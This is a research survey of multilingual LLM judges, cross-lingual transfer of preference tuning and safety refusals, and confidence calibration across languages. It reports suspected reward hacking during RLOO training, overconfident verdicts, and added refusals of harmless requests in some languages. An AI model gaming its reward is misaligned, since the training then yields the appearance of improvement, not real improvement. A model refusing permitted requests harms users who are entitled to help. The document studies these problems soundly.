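One test used 311 exam questions in 23 languages. For each question, the judge saw the correct answer and a wrong one separately and decided whether to accept each. Jev's verdicts agreed with its own English verdicts 93.4% of the time on average, compared with 97.8% for GPT-6.1 and 85.7% for Qwen3.8 27B. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected.

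| Language | Jev | GPT-6.1 | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.6% | 97.3% | 89.9% |
| Albanian | 92.9% | 96.6% | 87.1% |
| Tajik | 87.1% | 96.6% | 80.5% |
| Swahili | 83.1% | 95.2% | 76.2% |
| Yoruba | 74.9% | 93.1% | 68.8% |

Liu and colleagues class the last four languages as low-resource, but Jev did almost as well in Albanian as in English. GPT-6.1 lost only about 4 points even in Yoruba, so a strong judge can check exam answers in that language. The study had no answer probabilities for GPT-6.1, so it couldn't test how far the judge's confidence can be trusted.

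Jev's additional errors in low-resource languages were mostly wrong answers that it accepted after rejecting them in English. They made up 8.25% of all its verdicts in these languages, compared with about 2% in the others. Half of the answers in the test were wrong, so Jev switched from rejecting to accepting about one wrong answer in six. The pattern resembles the generous scores in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, but Qwen mostly made the opposite error, rejecting correct answers that it had accepted in English.

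A stricter acceptance threshold might fix some of Jev's errors. In Tajik, its balanced accuracy was 6.5 points lower than in English, but its acceptance probabilities separated correct from wrong answers almost as well, with an AUROC of 96.0% against 97.8%. This suggests the threshold was in the wrong place. In Yoruba, the AUROC was only 86.6%, so moving the threshold can't recover all of the lost accuracy.

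Liu and colleagues also measured how well Jev's confidence distinguished its right verdicts from its wrong ones. The next table reports this as AUROC, with all languages combined. The pairwise and graded tasks use human ratings from MENLO, and the pairwise task excludes ties.

| Task | AUROC | Accuracy, all verdicts | Accuracy, confidence of at least 90% | Verdicts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting an exam answer | 0.84 | 89.6% | 98.5% | 47% |
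| Choosing the better of two answers | 0.68 | 74.6% | 84.0% | 53% |
| Grading an answer from 1 to 5 | 0.60 | 35.9% | 62.9% | 4% |

Jev's confidence was useful for exam answers, less useful for pairwise preferences and only slightly better than chance for grades. The preference result matters most for reward modelling. Jev was at least 90% confident in just over half of its choices, but human ratings supported only 84% of those. Where it was at least 95% confident, they supported 86.7%. Jev was therefore overconfident by at least 6 points in the first group and 8 in the second, although some of the disagreement may come from inconsistent human ratings. Since the results combine all languages, they don't show whether the problem was worse in Swahili than in English.

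Even when confidence identifies doubtful verdicts, the developer needs a better judge to review them. Sending the 10% of verdicts in which Jev was least confident to GPT-6.1 raised balanced accuracy on exam answers from 89.6% to 92.7%. Doing the same for pairwise preferences left accuracy at 74.6%, because GPT-6.1 agreed with the human ratings no more often than Jev did.

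## Whether preference-tuned behaviour carries over to other languages

Evaluators matter mainly because they help to train assistants. A developer who tunes an assistant on English preference pairs usually wants it to behave better in other languages too, such as Latvian. The tuning transfers if it changes the assistant's behaviour in a language that had no preference pairs in training, though the assistant may have learned from plenty of ordinary text in that language.

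### Helpfulness after tuning in one, five or 23 languages

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues tested whether preference-tuned behaviour carries over to other languages in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (July 2024). They used Aya 23 8B, an assistant for 23 languages that had not yet been preference-tuned, and translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages. One model from the company Cohere answered in English, and its answers were then translated. A second Cohere model, with better multilingual training, answered directly in each language. Cohere's reward model ranked the directly written answer higher 91% of the time, so outside English the pairs mostly trained the assistant to favour directly written text over translations.

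The team compared two training methods. DPO is offline and learns from a fixed set of preference pairs. RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning, is online, so the assistant writes new answers during training and the reward model scores them. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each tuned assistant with the original on 200 open-ended prompts per language. It could declare ties, so a win rate below 50% is still an improvement if it exceeds the loss rate. The table gives win and loss rates in percent.

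| Training data | DPO, all 23 languages | RLOO, all 23 languages | DPO, languages without pairs | RLOO, languages without pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 50,000 prompts | 43.3 / 40.6 | 46.4 / 38.9 | 42.9 / 40.9 | 46.3 / 39.3 |
| Five languages, 50,000 prompts | 43.8 / 39.1 | 54.4 / 35.8 | 43.3 / 39.5 | 54.9 / 35.5 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 47.0 / 37.1 | 54.0 / 38.0 | – | – |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 50.2 / 39.0 | 53.4 / 37.0 | – | – |

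English-only preference training helped the other 22 languages a little, with wins exceeding losses by 2 points under DPO and 7 under RLOO. Spreading the same number of prompts over English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese raised RLOO's margin of wins over losses to 19.4 points in the 18 languages without preference pairs. The averages imply a win rate of about 53% in the five training languages, so the other 18 did at least as well.

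Training on all 23 languages improved DPO further but not RLOO. With the largest dataset, RLOO got worse after half a pass through the data. Dang and colleagues suspect reward hacking, because more languages and prompts give the assistant more weaknesses in the reward model to exploit.

Aya 23 had already learned to follow instructions in all 23 languages, so these results don't show what would happen in a language the assistant writes badly. The results also rely on a language model as the only judge.

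### Toxicity after English-only tuning

A month earlier, Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, had reported much stronger transfer for a narrower behaviour. They used DPO to train six models on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then tested the models in 17 languages, using prompts designed to provoke toxic text and generating 25 short continuations per prompt.

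In mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. Aya 23 8B had the smallest relative drop, from 56.8% to 23.2%. Model size may not explain this difference, because Li and colleagues updated all the weights of the two smallest models but only a small added set in the larger ones. Tuning also made the text less fluent by an automatic measure and made the larger models' continuations less varied.

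The toxicity scores came from Perspective API, which supports only high- and mid-resource languages, so the study couldn't test languages such as Yoruba. Among the languages tested, toxicity in mGPT fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. Avoiding toxic text may also transfer more easily than refusing harmful requests, because the model only has to stop producing such text, whereas to refuse a request it must also recognise what the user is asking for.

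### Refusing harmful requests

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, studied refusal in 12 European languages. They took two Llama 3.1 models from which other developers had removed most of the tendency to refuse, and trained them with DPO on pairs in which the better answer declines a harmful request and the worse one complies. One dataset had 2,889 English pairs, and another had 2,889 pairs in each of the 12 languages. The table shows averages over the 11 languages other than English.

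| Model and training data | Harmful answers | Answers in the user's language |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, before tuning | 58.0% | 90.1% |
| 8B, English pairs | 2.7% | 65.3% |
| 8B, pairs in 12 languages | 3.7% | 65.6% |
| 70B, before tuning | 66.7% | over 99.9% |
| 70B, English pairs | 5.6% | over 99.9% |
| 70B, pairs in 12 languages | 0.5% | 98.5% |

Training on English preference pairs restored most of the refusals in both models, but the 70B model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. With pairs in 12 languages, these rates were 1.5% and 0.7%. Some of that improvement may come from having twelve times as many pairs. Both models had learned to refuse before other developers removed the behaviour, and restoring it may be easier than teaching it for the first time.

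English was also a better source than most other languages. In separate runs, the 8B model still gave harmful answers to 6.2% of Latvian requests after training on English preference pairs, compared with 8.1% after training on Latvian pairs. Training on Latvian pairs transferred badly, and the model still gave harmful answers to 35% of English requests and 33% of Polish ones.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) report the broadest test in *How I Aligned Your Model*. They fine-tuned three assistants on refusals and on helpful answers to harmless requests in 44 languages, then applied DPO to the assistants' own answers. They tested the assistants in those languages and in 16 others that had no safety training data. The table shows how often the assistants gave harmful answers in languages other than English.

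| Assistant | Training languages, before | Training languages, after | Other 16 languages, before | Other 16 languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

Many of the 16 languages are closely related to training languages. For example, Bosnian is close to Croatian, and Galician is close to Portuguese. Basque and Georgian have no close relative in the training data, but Llama's rate of harmful answers still fell from 29.2% to 1.5% in Basque and from 21.3% to 2.2% in Georgian.

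Most of the improvement came before DPO. Across all the test languages, fine-tuning alone cut Llama's rate from 15.9% to 1.7%, and the rate was 2.0% after DPO. The study is good evidence that safety training as a whole transfers, but weak evidence about preference tuning.

Safety training also worked poorly in some languages, which the averages don't show. Apertus's rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa, neither of which had safety training data. Olmo's rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic did have such data. Unwanted caution can also spread to other languages. After training, Apertus refused more harmless requests in Irish and Welsh, although it refused fewer on average.

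Results also depend on the model. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that after safety training in high-resource languages only, Qwen3-8B still gave harmful answers to 5.9% of prompts in one multilingual test, compared with 1.2% for Gemma 2 9B. On a second test, Qwen3-8B's rate was 23.4%.

### Answering in the user's language

After English-only tuning, the 8B model that Krasnodębska and colleagues trained gave harmful answers to 3.6% of Slovak requests, but only 23.4% of its answers were in Slovak. A refusal in the wrong language may be safe but useless to the person who asked, and measuring only harmful answers would miss this problem.

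English training pairs aren't the only reason the 8B model answers in the wrong language. Training on pairs in 12 languages did no better on average, and after training on German pairs alone, the model answered only 17% of German requests in German. Even before tuning, it answered 26% of Slovak requests in another language. The 70B model almost always used the right language, but its original refusals had been removed separately from the 8B model's, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. OpenAI's widely available GPT-OSS 20B has the same problem. It rarely gave harmful answers in the study, but it nearly always refused in English, with the same stock sentence.

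*GRPO Beyond English* includes runs that trained models on a single language with a reward favouring reasoning in the language of the prompt. When prompted in a new language, these models reasoned in their training language 51% of the time and in the user's language only 35% of the time. Models trained on 11 languages consistently used the user's language, including languages absent from training.

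A likely explanation is that German-only training fits two rules equally well, either to reason in German or to reason in the user's language, and adding other languages rules out the first. However, the experiment concerned the reasoning that precedes an answer and involved no preference data.

Developers can also train a model directly to respond in the intended language. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) used ORPO, a method similar to DPO that needs no reference model, to make wrong-language text less likely. This reduced language confusion without hurting performance on Korean knowledge questions.

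Suppressing English completely lowered accuracy more in *TLPO* (2026). With DPO, average accuracy on general tasks fell from 58.2% to 54.6%, and 72.7% of answers passed the language check. The paper's own method, which trains at the level of single tokens, did better on both, with 56.2% accuracy and a 77.6% pass rate. Models may lose accuracy because they rely on English for some of their knowledge and reasoning.

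### Reasoning and factual knowledge

Reasoning skills transfer more readily than the choice of language, though they transfer less well to Swahili than to better-resourced languages. In *GRPO Beyond English*, English training raised Swahili accuracy by 17.3 points on the kinds of task used in training, about half the 32.2-point gain from training in Swahili. On new kinds of task, English training added 9.1 points in English and 5.9 in Swahili. Some combinations of model and training language also caused large losses in other languages, which the averages don't show.

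Refusal training had little effect on factual knowledge. The 8B model's average score on a multilingual knowledge test was 52.35% before English-only tuning and 52.36% after. The test included Chinese and Korean, which had no refusal pairs in any of the datasets. But an assistant can know a fact and still agree with a user who gets it wrong, and the test doesn't show whether training it out of that habit in English would also work in Latvian.

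### Do shared representations explain transfer?

The usual explanation for transfer is that a multilingual model represents the same idea similarly in different languages. If English training changes how the model handles an insult, it will also change how it handles the same insult in Spanish.

Li and colleagues found direct evidence in mGPT that toxicity in different languages depends partly on the same neurons. They trained a toxicity classifier on English comments and used it to help find 36 neurons, out of the model's 196,608, that contributed to toxic text. Several of these neurons made words on the same theme more likely in many languages at once. Turning down all 36 reduced average toxicity across 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, on a scale from 0 to 1, which shows that the neurons affect toxicity. DPO training on English pairs also made them less active in every language. These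 results come from only one small model.

If the explanation is right, behaviour should transfer best between languages that the model represents most similarly. The researchers measured similarity with bilingual sentence retrieval. For a sentence in Hindi, for example, they found the English sentence with the closest internal representation in the model and checked whether it was the correct translation. Retrieval accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the percentage drop in toxicity. Spanish, Dutch and other Romance and Germanic languages scored high on both, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest drops. Those four also had the least text in mGPT's training data, so the correlation may partly reflect how well the model learned each language.

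For low-resource languages, the explanation predicts weak transfer, because the model has had little chance to link them with English. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for such links between English and Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how the models' internal representations of harmful and harmless English prompts differed, then what percentage of that difference appeared in each African language.

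Most scores were below 10%, and some were negative. Swahili in Llama was the exception at 27%, but Swahili scored −7% in Mistral, so the link depends on the model as well as the language. Native speakers had corrected the prompts, so bad translation is unlikely to explain the low scores.

Oppong and colleagues didn't examine the models' answers, however, so their scores can't show how the models would behave. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, safety training without any Hausa data lowered Llama's rate of harmful answers in Hausa from 8.7% to 3.6%. The rate before training was lower than in German (10.6%), perhaps because the model writes Hausa too badly to give much harmful help. The training did transfer to Hausa, but more weakly than to Basque, as the explanation predicts.

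Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, came closer to a causal test. Earlier work had found that models represent refusal in nearly the same way across 14 languages, but only one of them, Yoruba, was clearly low-resource. Ivanova studied Qwen2.5 14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, with Yoruba for comparison. Of these four languages, Belarusian was the only one in which the model represented refusal much as it did in English.

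Strengthening the English refusal signal inside the model nearly eliminated compliance with harmful requests in Belarusian. In Bashkir and Tajik, compliance fell from about 90% to just over 40%. The English signal therefore had a substantial effect even in languages where the representations looked quite different, and comparing representations alone would have underestimated this effect. The prompts were machine translations that Ivanova checked using knowledge of related languages, so some of the difference may come from translation errors.

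Shared representations don't easily explain why training on English pairs worked less well in the larger Llama model. In Slovenian, the 8B model gave harmful answers to only 2.1% of requests, about a tenth of the 70B model's rate, although one would normally expect a larger model to link English and Slovenian better. The 8B model answered more than half of the Slovenian requests in another language. If it was switching to English, it may have refused because it was already writing in the language of its training pairs. Switching languages can't be the only way refusal transferred, because the 8B model answered nearly all Spanish requests in Spanish and gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of them.

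## How tuning changes an assistant's own confidence outside English

Tuning can change an assistant's confidence as well as its behavior. As with evaluators, that confidence is useful in Yoruba only if it falls when accuracy does. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) questions whether it is reliable enough across languages to decide which requests to pass to a larger model. Unlike an evaluator or a decision model, the assistant judges its own answer. Most studies give it multiple-choice questions and treat the probability of the option it picks as its confidence.

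### Early evidence

In *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (2022), Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues trained two older multilingual models on English examples of four classification tasks. On XNLI, the sentence-pair test that Du and colleagues also used, the larger model's ECE was 7.3% in English, 13.3% on average in other languages and 19.1% in Swahili.

Fitting a temperature on English data cut the average calibration error outside English to 6.7%, and adding label smoothing, explained below, cut it to 4.9%. Fitting the temperature on examples in each target language instead cut it to 4.1%, so most of the improvement was possible without target-language data. The best method depended on the task; on a test of commonsense reasoning, an English temperature lowered the error only from 20.1% to 16.0%, while label smoothing alone lowered it to 5.5%.

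In *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, Yang, Roth and colleagues (2023) trained five models to answer questions in English. The models' average expected calibration error (ECE) was 7.3% in English and 18.0% in 11 other languages. Replacing five sixths of the English training examples with translations lowered one model's average ECE from 12.2% to 5.6%, but raised its ECE in English from 3.7% to 10.5%. For another model, mT5, the same change lowered the average ECE only from 23.3% to 21.0%.

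### What instruction tuning does

Instruction tuning is the supervised fine-tuning stage that usually comes before preference tuning. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned three base models on three public datasets in high-resource languages. They tested the models on MMLU-ProX, which has exam questions with up to ten answer options in 29 languages, and Global-MMLU, which has questions with four options in 42 languages. Each test uses the same questions in every language.

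The table shows averages over all the languages in Global-MMLU. The last column is for models tuned with label smoothing.

| Model and tuning data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, OpenHermes | 32.6% | 37.2% | 5.1% | 31.7% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Tulu 3 | 32.6% | 35.9% | 5.1% | 18.5% | 4.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Alpaca | 32.6% | 37.0% | 5.1% | 24.2% | 17.0% |
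| Mistral 7B, OpenHermes | 35.4% | 37.2% | 4.1% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
| Mistral 7B, Tulu 3 | 35.4% | 39.1% | 4.1% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca | 35.4% | 34.8% | 4.1% | 19.2% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenHermes | 43.1% | 43.9% | 2.3% | 7.1% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 | 43.1% | 44.0% | 2.3% | 7.3% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 43.1% | 44.0% | 2.3% | 16.2% | 13.1% |

Average calibration got worse in all nine cases, while accuracy improved by less than 5 points or fell slightly. The pattern was less consistent on MMLU-ProX, where tuning Mistral on OpenHermes or Tulu 3 slightly lowered its expected calibration error (ECE).

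Huang and colleagues emphasise that confidence rises even in low-resource languages that the tuning data don't contain. The clearest case is Gemma in Yoruba. After tuning on OpenHermes, its accuracy rose from 27.6% to 29.6%, where guessing would give 25%, but its ECE rose from 6.8% to 24.0%. With the same data, though, Mistral's ECE in Yoruba fell slightly and Llama's barely changed.

In all nine cases in the paper's detailed results, expected calibration error (ECE) rose more in English than in Yoruba and ended up higher in English. The average rise was 13.6 points in English and 4.9 in Yoruba. So instruction tuning can make a model overconfident in a language it wasn't tuned on, but these results don't show that it widens the gap with English.

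### How label smoothing works

Training normally tells a model that the right option has a probability of 1 and every other option has 0. Label smoothing moves a small share β of the probability from the right option and spreads it evenly over all K options:

target for the right option = 1 − β + β/K

target for each other option = β/K.

With four options and β = 0.1, the targets are 92.5% for the right option and 2.5% for each of the others. Ordinary training can always lower the loss by pushing the right option closer to 100%, even when the model already picks it every time. With smoothing, the loss starts to rise again once the right option's probability passes 92.5%. The same principle applies in instruction tuning, where the options are all the tokens that could come next.

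Smoothing can work without target-language data because the model uses the same weights, including the same output layer, for every language. If smoothing during English training makes extreme probabilities less common, they may become less common in Yoruba too. But smoothing doesn't use any information about how accurate the model is in Yoruba, so it can't match confidence to accuracy there except by luck or by making the model generally unsure.

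For Gemma in Yoruba, smoothing lowered the ECE from 24.0% to 6.5% with almost no change in accuracy. The model's average entropy, which would be 2 if it gave all four options equal probability, rose from 1.30 to 1.84. Its probabilities now reflected that it was close to guessing. This is better than false certainty, but it doesn't help a user decide which Yoruba answers to trust. AUROC would show whether the remaining differences in confidence distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but Huang and colleagues don't report it.

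Smoothing sometimes made calibration worse. After tuning on Alpaca, Mistral's expected calibration error (ECE) in Amharic rose from 14.4% without smoothing to 20.4% with β = 0.1 and 32.1% with β = 0.2. Du and colleagues found that smoothing made their decision models slightly more overconfident outside English, so developers should test it in each language before relying on it.

### Better confidence from earlier layers

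Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, measured calibration in eight model families using human-translated tests. The table shows results for Llama 3 and Aya on exam questions in 15 languages. The low-resource group is Arabic, Bengali, Hindi, Indonesian, Swahili and Yoruba, and the high-resource group includes English.

| Languages | Llama 3, accuracy | Llama 3, ECE | Llama 3, AUROC | Aya, accuracy | Aya, ECE | Aya, AUROC |
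|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.2% | 4.6% | 80.4% | 57.4% | 20.7% | 74.7% |
| High-resource | 46.6% | 21.7% | 67.4% | 51.7% | 24.3% | 70.9% |
| Low-resource | 36.3% | 23.0% | 61.1% | 38.0% | 29.6% | 65.2% |
| Yoruba alone | 27.4% | 8.2% | 58.0% | 26.4% | 30.1% | 60.7% |

AUROC was 6 to 16 points lower outside English in all eight families, so confidence was a poorer guide to which answers were right. Llama had a low ECE in Yoruba, but its answers were barely better than guessing, and its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

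Some of Llama's ECE figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's other results. In Chinese, its reported ECE is 41.9%, but its Brier score is only 0.196. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Llama was right 23.1% of the time, so always stating 23.1% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.178. Its actual confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 50.6%), so being off by 42 points on average should add at least 0.42² ≈ 0.18, bringing the score to about 0.35 or higher. The AUROC results are therefore safer evidence of a gap with English than Llama's ECE.

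Aya was overconfident in every language, while Llama was underconfident outside English. Huang and colleagues instead found overconfidence after tuning a Llama base model, but the two papers studied different tuning and measured confidence differently. Huang and colleagues rescaled the options' probabilities to add up to 1. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, at least in their layer-by-layer tests, used each option's probability among all possible tokens, which lowers confidence whenever the model gives any probability to other tokens.

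Zhou, Zhang and colleagues measured calibration at each layer of the models to find where it goes wrong. Normally, only the last layer feeds the output step that turns internal numbers into token probabilities. The researchers applied this step to each earlier layer too, and recorded how much probability that layer gave to the model's final answer. The last layer was the best calibrated in English, but in most other languages a somewhat earlier layer was better, usually from the 24th of Llama's 32 layers onward.

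Their explanation is that these earlier layers represent meaning in a way that languages share, while the last layers turn that meaning into words and have adapted mainly to English. The explanation fits other research on what the layers do, but the experiment doesn't show that English-centred tuning caused the problem.

A layer can also have a low ECE without reliably separating right answers from wrong ones. Llama got 18% of the Bengali mathematics answers right, and its 23rd layer had an ECE of 1.6% by one measure, but giving every answer about 18% confidence would achieve the same. The earlier layers still contained useful information, since averaging a separately chosen set of layers for each language raised Llama's AUROC on new exam questions from 64.1% to 72.9%. The same method reduced Aya's ECE from 24.4% to 11.4%, but its AUROC stayed at about 68%. Choosing the layers also requires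 labelled questions in every language.

*Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026) found that some of this internal information transfers between languages without new labels. The researchers trained a small classifier on a model's internal representations of French questions and answers to predict whether each answer was right. With Qwen3 8B on one set of questions, the classifier's AUROC was 82% in French and Spanish, 73% in Polish and 70% in English. It relied mostly on the model's middle layers. The study included no low-resource language, where the shared representations are likely to be weaker.

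### Adding English to the prompt

If a model knows more in English, a developer might translate the question into English or show it in both languages. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (Mitra and Agrawal, 2026) compares these options in nine languages. The table gives accuracy and ECE, after temperature scaling, for the paper's low-resource group, which includes only Urdu and Yoruba.

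| Test and model | Urdu or Yoruba only | English only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6% / 12.4% | 44.3% / 12.8% | 44.3% / 14.1% |
| Belebele, Qwen3 4B | 46.0% / 9.4% | 85.4% / 6.5% | 81.7% / 9.3% |
| MMLU-ProX, Llama 3.1 8B | 23.5% / 10.0% | 29.4% / 13.1% | 33.7% / 13.5% |
| MMLU-ProX, Qwen3 4B | 28.6% / 12.8% | 35.9% / 18.2% | 44.6% / 17.6% |

On the reading questions in Belebele, English nearly doubled Qwen's accuracy and improved its calibration. On the exam questions in MMLU-ProX, showing both languages gave the highest accuracy for both models but also raised the expected calibration error (ECE). A developer who adds English to improve accuracy may therefore need to recalibrate the model's confidence.

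Llama's results on Belebele are odd. The English versions of the Urdu and Yoruba questions should be about as easy as those for French or Spanish, where Llama's group scored 81.8% with English prompts. In two examples that Mitra and Agrawal print, the English prompt produced a blank or invalid answer, so some of the failure may come from the answer format. Their English text also came with the tests, whereas an assistant would have to translate the user's question first and could make mistakes.

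### Asking the assistant how sure it is

Users don't normally see option probabilities, so they rely on the confidence an assistant states. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3 to state its confidence on a scale from 1 to 9. On general-knowledge questions, the ECE of the stated confidence was 26.9% in English and 41.1% on average in other languages. In mathematics, the figures were 12.8% and 23.8%.

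An assistant's confidence in the same answer can change with the language of the instruction to judge it. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, had ten open models judge whether their own answers were true and used the probability of the word "True" as the confidence. Changing only the language of this instruction shifted the average expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 4 points. In one case, a correct French answer received a confidence of 1.00 with English or French instructions and less than 0.001 with Chinese or Hindi ones.

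Calibration results also depend on who grades the answers. Yeom and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 19.8 points higher for questions in English than for those in Hindi. An LLM judge marked so many wrong options as correct that its labels would have reduced the gap to 3.8 points. If the models were overconfident, measuring their confidence against those labels would have made them look better calibrated in Hindi than they were.

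Assistants can also express doubt through phrases such as "I'm not certain". *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that models often used confident wording for wrong answers in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The models hedged more in Japanese than in English, but this doesn't necessarily give readers a more accurate impression of how reliable the answers are, because speakers of different languages use and interpret such phrases differently.

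There is little evidence from low-resource languages. Yeom and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Krause and colleagues in which a model was less accurate on Hindi and Amharic questions but didn't hedge its answers. If current assistants do the same, Amharic speakers get more wrong answers than English speakers without any more warning.

### The missing evidence on preference tuning

None of these studies isolates the effect of preference tuning. Huang and colleagues tested instruction tuning alone, and Zhou, Zhang and colleagues compared models that differ in much more than their preference data. No published study seems to measure an assistant's calibration before and after preference tuning in several languages, let alone in Yoruba or Swahili.

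There is good reason to expect tuning to change an assistant's confidence. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) writes out the usual objective of reinforcement learning from a reward model, and nothing in it rewards accurate confidence. For a given prompt, the ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an assistant gives a right answer 60% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time, and β is 0.5. If the reward model scores the right answer 1 point higher, that answer's probability rises to about 92%. If it scores the wrong answer 1 point higher instead, the wrong answer's probability rises to about 83%.

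Preference tuning could therefore make an assistant more certain without making it more accurate in a language where the reward model often ranks answers incorrectly. The effect would be weaker if the reward model's margins were also smaller in that language. Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution, and much of the change may come from English pairs, so the formula can't predict which language would be worst affected.

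*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) proposes reducing the problem by building calibration into the reward during reinforcement learning, and extends the approach to DPO. Assistants trained with its modified method scored about the same as those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on two English tests of instruction-following and conversation. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues suggest penalising calibration error separately in each language during preference tuning, but they leave this to future work.

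## Rewards and judges built for many languages

A developer can correct an evaluator's scores and confidence separately in each language, but a better evaluator would need less correcting. CAPO and CROCO, described earlier, change how an assistant learns from preference pairs, while other methods change the judge or the reward.

### A judge that reasons in many languages

In *mR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained judge models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Each judge takes a request, one or two answers, and a rubric that describes what makes an answer good. It can choose between two answers, grade a single answer, or mark a single answer right or wrong.

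The team started with more than 3 million public examples, including human preferences, exam questions and safety judgments. They used GPT-4.1 to write any missing rubrics. A large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, then judged each example in three ways. In the first, everything except the request and answers was in English. In the second, the instructions and rubric were in the language of the request, and in the third, the reasoning was too. The team kept only examples that the model judged correctly all three ways, so that they could compare the languages on the same material. They dropped those that a smaller model solved in all five attempts and sampled 100,000 of the rest. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models on the large model's reasoning and verdicts, from the easiest examples to the hardest.

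The table shows accuracy on M-RewardBench, in percent, before and after this training.

| Instructions and rubric | Reasoning | Qwen3 4B | mR3 4B | Qwen3 14B | mR3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 84.6 | 87.3 | 88.4 | 89.1 |
| Target language | English | 82.0 | 87.5 | 87.6 | 89.2 |
| Target language | Target language | 75.9 | 85.5 | 82.5 | 87.7 |

After training, the language of the instructions hardly mattered, but reasoning in English still worked best. Training helped most when the judge had to reason in the target language, which is useful if, for example, a Hindi speaker needs to check its reasoning. When the instructions and reasoning were both in English, training improved the larger judge's score by less than a point. The ordinary Qwen3.6 judge that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2026 scored 90.8% on the same benchmark, so a newer general model can do better without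 this training.

The larger judge's accuracy rose by 1.7 points on MM-Eval and by 0.9 on human preferences in Indonesian. Its biggest gain was in detecting toxic text in 27 languages, where its F1 score rose from 78.4 to 90.2. About half of the training examples concern safety, which probably explains this gain. However, an older model, Qwen2.5 14B, scored 91.3 without the training and slightly less with it.

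The training data covers 72 languages very unevenly. About 95% of the examples come from the top two levels of a common six-level scale of language resources. At the other end, 22 languages, including Klingon, have 34 examples in total, so any improvement in them must come almost entirely from training in other languages. Such transfer occurred in Telugu, which was absent from the training data. Training raised the larger judge's accuracy on Telugu school mathematics from 80.5% to 88.7% when it reasoned in Telugu, and its accuracy reached 92.0% when it reasoned in English.

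Training on the English reasoning translated into other languages worked much less well than training on reasoning that the large model wrote directly in each target language. On Swahili school mathematics, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 22.6% when it reasoned in Swahili. It scored 32.0% after training on the translated reasoning and 78.0% after training on the directly written reasoning.

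Twenty native speakers of 12 languages rated the judges' reasoning from 1 to 3. When reasoning in the target language, mR3 averaged 2.78 for factual accuracy and 2.67 for logic, compared with 2.06 and 2.05 for the untrained Qwen3. Each language had fewer than two raters on average, and the ratings don't measure whether speakers would agree with the verdicts.

Anugraha and colleagues also used the larger judge to choose preference pairs and trained an assistant on them with DPO. The assistant's win rate against GPT-4.1-mini in 23 languages rose from 39.1% to 45.2%, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini itself. A 49-billion-parameter judge from the HelpSteer3 project produced an assistant with a higher win rate, 47.0%, although the judge had scored almost 10 points lower than mR3 on MM-Eval. mR3's assistant did better on questions about regional knowledge, scoring 68.8% against 66.1%. Once again, an evaluator's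 test accuracy didn't reliably predict how good an assistant it would produce.

The method takes a lot of compute to set up because the large model judges every example three times. The finished judge also takes more compute to run than a classifier, because it writes out its reasoning for each verdict instead of scoring the answer in one run.

### Using disagreement between translations

*When Languages Disagree* improves a judge without any training. The judge translates the item into several languages, typically four, and gives a verdict and a reason in each. The method then computes the agreement between the K verdicts:

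agreement = (pairs of languages with the same verdict) / (K(K − 1) / 2).

If agreement is below 0.8, the judge receives all its earlier verdicts and reasons and judges again, for up to three rounds. With four languages, a three-to-one split gives 3/6 = 0.5, so the threshold in effect requires a unanimous verdict.

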